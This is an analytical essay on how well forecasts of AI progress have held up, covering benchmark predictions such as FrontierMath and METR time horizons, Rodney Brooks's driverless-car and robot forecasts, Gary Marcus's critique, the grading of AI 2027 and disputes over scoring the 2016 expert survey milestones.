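One of the first questions was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score panellists saw was 19%, from April 2025. The median expert predicted scores of 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public's median prediction for 2030 was 50%.

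The first of these forecasts was about ten points too low, a modest error. The median expert's upper-quartile figure for 2025 was 41.3%, just above the actual result. Todd reports that the score then rose to 94% by September 2026, higher than the median expert's upper-quartile figure of 93% for the end of 2030. Todd, who counts himself among the more optimistic panellists, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

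The forecasts for difficult programming problems were even further off. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

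However, the 33% score means GPT-5.2 solved five problems out of only 15. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems AI had already solved. That is still fast progress for a few weeks, but much less than a jump from one to five suggests.

Panellists also forecast time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of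 the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

The median expert in that survey gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same odds by 2028. METR reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Its figures are for a 50% success rate, so they can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, but they show how fast horizons were growing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

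Even people who follow these numbers closely have underestimated how fast they would rise. In mid-January, a writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published predictions for the year, including one for the 50% time horizon that was clearly too low by early March.

Forecasters also underestimated AI's use and revenue. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumed very rapid progress, put the leading AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

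### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors on problems that nobody had solved. They expected AI to take much longer with these than with benchmark problems, which have known answers.

The best-known open problems in mathematics are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Todd notes that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of this standing was about 2054.

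LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gathered forecasts from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. LEAP's panellists expected success sooner than respondents to the AI Impacts survey did, but their question was easier because help with a human proof would count. Opinions on 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

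In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the question of whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November and was also found with AI. The Navier–Stokes result came about 28 years before the survey's median date, and a year after LEAP's experts had given a 10% chance of such a result by 2027. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

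Some of LEAP's low figures reflected the prize rules more than the mathematics. The rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and the one earlier award took more than seven. Panellists who thought the question required an award considered 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible, however good AI became. This may partly explain why the 10% and 20% forecasts were so low. It hardly affects the 2040 forecast, because most solutions found in the early 2030s would have passed any waiting period by then.

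In their written reasons, panellists with low forecasts argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can go unsolved after a whole career of work. They thought the Millennium problems needed new concepts and perhaps a new kind of AI system. Several relied on the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

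Panellists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within 12 to 18 months. The solution came after 20 months, from a different company. Many panellists with low forecasts had ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate publicity. Todd names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few others who foresaw the breakthrough in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

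Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027. He had not expected AI to progress on FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Forecasters had underestimated AI at school-level mathematics for similar reasons. After the jump on MATH in 2022, Metaculus users shortened their forecast for an Olympiad gold medal from about ten years to about seven, and it took only three. The 2016 panel had predicted that AI would take more than 40 years to prove publishable theorems.

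One mathematical forecast has been harder to grade. Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After dozens of AI-proved theorems appeared, it concluded that the prediction had failed, but on closer inspection it found the case more ambiguous.

### Why the forecasts were low

One of the two main reasons Todd gives for his errors is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and he had also given too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

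Averaging an old trend and a new one can produce a large error when growth compounds. Suppose a measure doubled every eight months under the old trend and doubles every four months under the new one. Over two years, the old trend multiplies it by 8 and the new trend by 64. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of six months, the midpoint, will expect a 16-fold increase, which is a quarter of the true figure if the new trend holds.

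His second reason was that he had not fully appreciated that, with steady progress on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. He had been inclined to treat it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every half-year gives a forecast of 12% two years later, while doubling every half-year gives 64%. Doubling must stop before 100%, so scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top.

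The FrontierMath forecasts allow a rough test of this explanation. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, but the panellists saw only the April figure of 19%. A straight line from 1% to 19% gives 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. The experts' median forecasts were lower, at 31% and 55%, which means they expected progress to slow. Misreading the curve therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the panel's forecasts, though it may explain Todd's.

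Their written comments support this. Some low forecasters believed that scores on the benchmark had already plateaued at 19%. Others thought that AI companies would run short of good mathematical training data or had little reason to care about mathematics. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at advanced work because they only reproduce patterns in language. High forecasters pointed out that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and that mathematics suits current training methods because a computer can often check the answer.

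A mechanical rule would not have solved the problem either. An S-shaped curve drawn through the same two FrontierMath scores gives 77% for the end of 2025, almost twice the actual 41%, though its 98% for September 2026 is close to the actual 94%.

Todd's first reason also affects how much we can conclude from the whole record. In early 2025, forecasting something between the two trends was a sensible response to uncertainty, and those forecasts would have been too high if progress had returned to its earlier pace. Because the faster trend continued, everyone who hedged this way was too low on nearly every question at once. The misses since 2025 on FrontierMath, programming, time horizons and revenue may therefore mostly reflect one wrong judgement about the trend, rather than a dozen separate failures. The misses from 2021 and 2022 cannot have the same cause, so they are separate evidence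 that forecasters tend to predict too little progress.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were more accurate. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, about twice what most panellists expected, and in October his prediction looked about right. He thinks he may have been too optimistic in only one forecast, that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year.

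## The case that progress was slower than forecast

People who think AI has progressed more slowly than forecast usually judge it by products rather than test scores. They say optimists promised driverless cars, household robots and the end of whole professions by dates that have now passed. They accept that laboratories keep producing impressive results, but argue that an ability shown in a test takes many years to become something people can rely on, and decades to change the economy.

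People often confuse three quantities in this argument. Capability is what an AI system can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment is how widely people use it and pay for it. Economic effect is the change it makes to output, wages and jobs. These can change at very different speeds, so a forecaster can be too cautious about one and too bold about another. The benchmark forecasts that proved too low were about capability, whereas most of the broken promises were about deployment.

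### The driverless cars of 2017

The best-documented failed predictions are about driverless cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, kept a copy of a web page from March 2017 that listed predictions by executives and companies. Brooks reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021) that 12 of the 21 predictions had already lapsed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he counted 20 predictions, of which 18 were due and none had come true, even late.

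Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In July 2020 he predicted full autonomy within the year, and that December he predicted it for 2021. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. That October Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, and in November he cut the target to doubling the fleet.

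These failures are better evidence about executives' forecasts than about researchers'. Executives gain from optimism, and Brooks thinks Musk's predictions raised Tesla's share price. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines could do truck drivers' work by 2027. That date is later than at least 18 of the 20 on Brooks's list, and it has not yet passed.

Brooks rejects the pandemic as an excuse for missed forecasts. He thinks forecasts of new technology are too early because forecasters leave no time for unexpected events such as a pandemic.

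### Brooks's own dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight to counter what he saw as hype. He promised to grade them every New Year until 2050, when he will be 95. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" (NET) a certain year, others that it will happen "by" (BY) a certain year, and a few combine the two. He marked the least likely events "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

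In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks gave early grades to seven of his predictions dated 2026 to 2028 because he thought their outcomes were already clear. That left 19 open, none due before 2030. The table shows some of his predictions about cars, robots and AI.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Held; Waymo, Google's service, was in five at the end of 2025 |
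| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as held; Waymo planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that stops anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Disputed; Waymo offered something similar in 2024 |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | First date held; second in doubt |
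| A robot that takes a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as held |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models |
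| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | Demonstration not before 2023, use in 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but were, if anything, a little too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

However, his scoring method makes his forecasts look more accurate than they were. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct whether it happens in 2028 or 2128, so he can expect it far too soon and still be marked correct. For example, he predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and counted this as correct although nobody seemed to be working on one. Only his few "by" dates test whether he expected things too soon. He also gave no probabilities, unlike the 2016 survey respondents, so nobody can calculate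 a Brier score for him.

Whether Brooks's taxi prediction for 2032 has already missed depends on what "driverless" means. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like what he had predicted, eight years early. He did not count it as a miss, because remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He has since agreed to count services with remote staff for his 50-city prediction, because he expects to be right anyway. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he could defend it only by arguing that Waymo's stops are too restricted, and most passengers would probably say driverless taxis arrived in 2024.

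The remote staff do matter for deployment. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. This reliance on people reduces the savings from removing the driver, which may slow the cars' spread even where they drive well.

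### Robots and language models

Brooks's case is strongest on robots, where capability as well as deployment has fallen short. In January 2026 he knew of no laboratory that had shown a household robot crossing a cluttered home with even one step in it, which a child of three or four can do. Humanoid robots dance and somersault in videos, but he says they have practised each routine for the exact floor and walls involved. He expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

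Brooks's record on language models is poor. He points out that he predicted a new "next big thing" would arrive in 2023 or later and build on work already published, and that the transformer paper had appeared in 2017. He admits he had no idea that the paper would lead to language models. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same scorecard. In his 2018 list, he also predicted that the popular press would be reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over.

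In 2021 he listed GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, among the year's "overhyped stupidities". Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, quoted his warning that another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", but none has come in the nearly three years since.

Brooks now says that language models produce something that sounds like an answer rather than answering the question. When he first used ChatGPT, for a programming job on Apple's M1 chip, it described library functions that did not exist. He thinks useful products will depend on mechanisms that limit what a model can say and do. He accepts that coding assistants have made real progress, in what he calls a narrow field. More recently, he predicted that in the ten years to 2036, good products will need models that can explain which data led to their answers. That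 prediction has no threshold, so it will be hard to grade.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

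That correction separates two of the three quantities. Hinton's forecast was about capability, and software did learn to match specialists on some kinds of scan. His advice to stop training radiologists was about deployment, and it would have been sound only if hospitals had adopted the software quickly and radiologists did little except read images. But they also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and talk to patients.

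### What deep learning was supposed to lack

Gary Marcus questioned the method itself, whereas Brooks wrote mostly about products. In January 2018, Marcus's *Deep Learning* set out ten criticisms and suggested that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". It quoted François Chollet, a Google researcher, who had written a month earlier that deep learning was yielding diminishing returns on the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Marcus did not expect deep learning to disappear, but he thought it would need other techniques to reach human-like flexibility.

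The wall did not appear. Scores on the MATH benchmark kept rising until AI had nearly solved the test, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for generations. Most of Marcus's individual criticisms described the systems of the time and had "thus far" in their headings, so later progress does not show that he was wrong in 2018. But we can check whether the weaknesses lasted.

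**Learning from few examples.** Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", defined as a sister over 10 but under 21. A person who reads that definition can immediately say whether they have any schmisters. Language models can now do this kind of learning easily, and in 2020 GPT-3 could already use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. The criticism still applies to training a model, which takes far more text than any person reads in a lifetime and, according to Brooks, costs billions of dollars for new models.

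Earlier deep learning systems had trouble transferring skills to new situations. A system that played the Atari game Breakout well failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In another experiment, adding irrelevant sentences to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models from 75% to 36%. Current models transfer skills much better when they work in text. Their high scores on FrontierMath are evidence of this, because its problems are unpublished and a model cannot simply recall the answers.

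Robots, including self-driving cars, still have trouble with unfamiliar situations. In November 2025 Brooks stood in the road to stop an empty Waymo from squeezing past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out. The car tried to pass three times, and he suspects that it turned round only after a remote worker intervened.

**Handling nested structure.** Sentences contain phrases inside other phrases, but most language models in 2018 treated a sentence as a sequence of words. Marcus thought they would have to rely on inadequate substitutes for real structure, such as a word's position. Computer programs and mathematical proofs are also deeply nested, and AI now writes both at a high level. Language models still take in text as a sequence, so the substitutes have worked far better than he expected.

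Marcus's broader claim, that deep learning needs other techniques, is harder to judge because many current systems combine a neural network with conventional software that runs code or checks proofs. He can count that software as the supplement he asked for, while his opponents can reply that the network provides most of the capability. His paper failed as a forecast of stalled progress, though several of the weaknesses he described persist in robots and cars.

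### The grading of *AI 2027*

The most careful numerical evidence for slower progress comes from the AI Futures Project, which expected progress to be very fast. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI companies automate their own programming and then their research, and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The first superhuman coder appears in March 2027. Ten months after publishing the scenario, the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened.

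The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the pace implied by each numerical prediction in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's does in the scenario. But OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

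The authors estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They sorted 15 predictions into categories, summarised each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

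The authors preferred to average by category because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. That is a good reason, but the 65% figure then depends on a judgement about which predictions matter, and other reasonable choices would give a smaller shortfall. The result for time horizons also depends on which curve is used, because the published graph contained an error. The 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve published with the scenario, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the curve the authors' model should have produced.

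In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Lifland et al. thought the scenario's account of early 2026, in which AI takes over much of the coding, had been accurate. Its account of mid-2026, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, had not come true.

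*AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median expectations, so it is not necessarily a failed forecast if events lag behind it. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecasts were 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to his *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, still well before his median.

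Journalists often missed this. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) treated 2027 as the authors' predicted year for AGI, and the AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 of substantial errors in earlier articles.

Lifland became more cautious during 2025, moving his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2035. But the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had brought forward his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

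In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by then. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the scenario no longer looks too fast on its central claim, that AI will accelerate AI research, so its record in 2025 is now weak support for the view that progress is slow.

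### From the test to the economy

Sceptics can accept all the laboratory progress and still say that forecasts of AI's effect on the world were too early. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that people make bad predictions by jumping between processes with very different speeds. He thinks a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, though hype about it can spread within months. Wide adoption then takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Technologies such as home electricity and container shipping took over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

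Driverless cars are Brooks's best example of slow deployment. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In August 2025 Waymo had an estimated 1,836 cars in five cities. A year later it had permission to run about 4,000 in San Francisco alone, which is rapid growth but still a tiny share of the city's cars. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes a research contribution he made 40 years ago that took 30 years to start becoming practical and is now used in drones and farm robots.

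Some software has been slow to spread as well. Perplexity and OpenAI launched web browsers in which an AI agent acts for the user, and Observer reported in April 2026 that the browsers had struggled to attract users. Walmart also had disappointing results from a trial of OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT. It did better with an assistant in its own app, which about half of the app's users had tried. Those who had tried it placed orders 35% larger on average than other customers did, though people who already spend more may be more likely to use it. *AI 2027* had predicted this pattern of personal assistants struggling while coding agents took off.

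Revenue is the main evidence against a general rule of slow deployment. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten Brooks's 20-year cycle for software to ten years, he replied that people always believe their own time is different. That is a fair warning, but customers have already paid these companies far more than his rule would lead one to expect.

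Most of the forecasts that proved too early were about machines in the physical world, while most that proved too late were about software, which helps reconcile the two records. A company can sell a language model to millions of people who already own computers, and can improve it for all of them at once. A driverless taxi company has to buy cars, get permission from each city and handle obstacles such as badly parked trucks. Epoch AI notes that people who doubt that benchmarks measure what matters can expect transformative AI to come late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks.

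Revenue is weak evidence about the third quantity because it measures what customers pay for AI rather than what they produce with it. The share of work tasks done with AI's help has a similar limitation, since it measures only how much people use AI. Revenue is also still small relative to the whole economy, since $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

Even in programming, where AI is strongest, estimates of the benefit differ widely. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast.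 Such self-reports may well be too high, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty when it graded its scenario. It found that the speed-up in AI companies' research was behind schedule, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. There is even less evidence for the economy as a whole, and ChatGPT, at four years old, is too recent to test Brooks's claim that such changes take half a century.

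## What counts as reaching a capability

Whether AI looks ahead of or behind forecasts depends partly on who decides that a forecast event has happened. Brooks can maintain that the driverless taxis he predicted have not arrived, even though people ride in Waymo's cars every day. Graders have had similar trouble deciding whether AI can do simpler tasks, such as writing a school essay. Loosely worded questions cause much of the difficulty, but the choice of questions and the way researchers combine the answers also matter.

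### What "feasible" leaves open

Under the 2016 survey's definition, a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible without one, because labs may not have tried it or may have succeeded without publishing. Levermore (2023) could check only public results in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, so he thought his count of ten milestones was probably too low.

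He also guessed at what labs could have done by then if they had started trying a year earlier. He gave a 40–50% chance that they would have managed two of these four tasks: winning at Angry Birds, folding laundry, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and mastering Go from no more games than a human professional plays. He had thought about it for less than 15 minutes and put little weight on the answer.

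Unreleased systems cause a similar problem. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, just after Levermore's cut-off. He thought it could write a good enough school essay and had in effect been ready by February, but he kept to his rule and didn't count the essay. Counting it would have raised his total to 11 and worsened the experts' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 wording, "achieved and made public", avoids this problem, but it means respondents are partly forecasting what companies will choose to attempt and publish.

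### One essay, two grades

Levermore's list of milestones met and the first table in Alexander's essay differ on only one of the 32 milestones, the high-school history essay. Grace and colleagues had asked when AI could write an essay on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors".

Levermore looked for an essay written entirely by AI that had earned high marks and found none. He found a university essay that barely passed and two history essays that a school teacher rated 9 out of 20 or lower. One reader gave ChatGPT the whaling question and sent the result to a history teacher, who gave it 5, perhaps 6, out of 9. A philosophy professor called a student's ChatGPT paper the best in the class, but Levermore suspected that the student had done some of the work.

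Alexander thought essays were an obvious use of ChatGPT and marked the milestone as met in 2023. The two gradings disagree partly because GPT-4 came out between them, and partly over what counts as a "high grade" and how much evidence a grader needs. The date is also uncertain, because Alexander wrote in June 2023 that AI had started writing such essays "last year". If so, the forecast that impressed him most was a year late instead of exactly right.

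### Grades that changed

The two graders' agreement on the other 31 milestones is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had discussed their grades with each other. Alexander had planned to mark speech transcription as unmet because he misremembered the standard as the best human transcribers rather than a typical human. Levermore changed two of his own grades after hearing Alexander's objections.

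One milestone required AI to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players but had not reliably beaten the champions. Levermore first counted this as success, then decided that "the best" meant the very best. Another reader thought either grade was reasonable. The milestone did not mention a limit on actions, but DeepMind had limited how many AlphaStar could take per minute so that it could not win on speed alone. A version without the limit might have beaten anyone.

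The other milestone was to explain a machine's moves, in any game that machines play well, so that a layman finds the explanation concise and complete. Levermore changed this from unmet to met after ChatGPT explained its moves to him in a game of Scrabble. He also asked it to imagine watching another program play an Atari game, and it clearly described the imagined play. These tests show that ChatGPT can produce a convincing explanation, which may be all the milestone's wording requires, but they don't show that the explanation is true.

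These two changes left the total at ten but raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, entirely because of the milestone for explaining moves. Levermore rounded the chance for StarCraft to 50%, so its squared error was 0.25 whether or not AI had succeeded. He rounded the chance for explaining moves to 10%, so changing that outcome raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average over 32 milestones by 0.025. Speeding up all the experts' forecasts by a factor of 1.2 had changed the score by about the same amount.

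Alexander's own tables are also inconsistent. His first table lists transcription as met in 2022 and the video task as met in 2021, but his later ones list both as unmet. If he had kept his first grades, he would have counted 11 milestones as arriving before the 2022 panel's dates instead of nine.

At least eight of the 32 grades were open to dispute in early 2023. Grading all the disputed milestones strictly gives five met, and grading them all generously gives 13. The Brier score could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.26. No grader took either extreme, but the range is wide enough to make the experts look much too optimistic or somewhat too cautious.

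### As good as whom?

Many of the disputes were about which people AI had to match. For transcription, the standard was a typical human listening to varied accents in a noisy place. OpenAI reported that its Whisper model came close to professional transcribers in English, which persuaded Levermore. A reader who tried Whisper on accented speech with background noise thought it did worse than a typical person.

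To meet the translation milestone, AI had to translate about as well as someone fluent in both languages but untrained in translation. Alexander was inclined to count this as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore marked it as unmet after asking three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did. The milestone required this level for "most popular languages", but neither of them tested that many.

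Short labels add to the confusion. Alexander's tables describe the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", but the survey's standard was the median clothing-store employee. Levermore labelled the video task as generating a video from a photograph, but the task was to watch a short video of a scene and produce a realistic one from a substantially different angle. Even Grace and colleagues described a chart of selected milestones as showing when AI would match human experts or professionals, though the chart included transcription, for which the standard was a typical human.

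Benchmarks have the same weakness. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn that the human scores used for comparison often lack rigour. A human score means little unless the testers report who took the test, how much time those people had and what tools they could use.

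### What kind of system counts?

Some milestones restrict what kind of system counts. The LEGO task rules out specialised robot hardware, and both Atari tasks rule out knowledge of particular games. Other milestones leave graders to guess whether a machine built for a single job counts.

The sorting milestone called for a system that learns to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore's evidence was an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard C++ method. That speed is impressive, but it doesn't show that the milestone was met.

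For the Python milestone, forecasters had to suppose that the system was "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI's Codex could write quicksort, but OpenAI had trained it on public code that included many copies of the program. A researcher at AI Impacts thought this ruled Codex out. Levermore replied that "given" referred to the request, not the training, just as a StarCraft program "given a video of the screen" may have trained on other material. His reading fits how people now use language models. But Codex did not settle the question that was interesting in 2016, which was whether a network could work out a program from examples.

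### Tasks that nobody tries

Angry Birds was the one milestone whose 90% date had passed without success by mid-2023. It was a natural choice in 2016 because it had its own contest at a leading AI conference. Levermore thinks AI had not won by 2023 mainly because no major lab was seriously trying. If he is right, the task may have been feasible for years, and the missed date reflects a change in researchers' interests more than slow progress.

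That explanation is convenient for anyone defending a failed forecast, and it is hard to test. Labs have little reason to announce failed attempts, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a task is difficult or has just been neglected.

### How the choice of questions tilts the record

Grace and colleagues developed their questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers, and the list reflects what the field cared about in 2016. Eight of the 32 milestones involve games, and companies have since moved their money from games to language models. None of the 32 involves making a picture from a written description, and the only programming task is to write simple algorithms.

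Benchmarks bias the record in the other direction. Researchers tend to build them where they expect progress and where answers are easy to mark, which favours mathematics and programming over housework. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament and the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were all about work on a computer or on paper. Brooks's list, by contrast, is largely about cars, robots and spaceflight. People who disagree about whether progress was fast or slow are therefore often judging different areas.

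This limits how far anyone can generalise from the low forecasts for MATH and FrontierMath to AI as a whole. Those forecasts were still errors, since the forecasters knew which test they were predicting.

A benchmark can also stop measuring progress. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, but many models since GPT-4 cluster in the high 80s, where scores barely distinguish them. Some scores may also reflect familiarity with the questions. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen some of the test in training.

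FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI's access is a reason for some caution about its results on the test, but it can't explain AI's later proofs of previously unproved theorems.

### An audit of the evidence

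*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) examined whether public data could support forecasts that extend a trend to a date. Costa had set out to make such a forecast from models' capabilities and the computing power used to train them, but found that the data were insufficient without strong assumptions.

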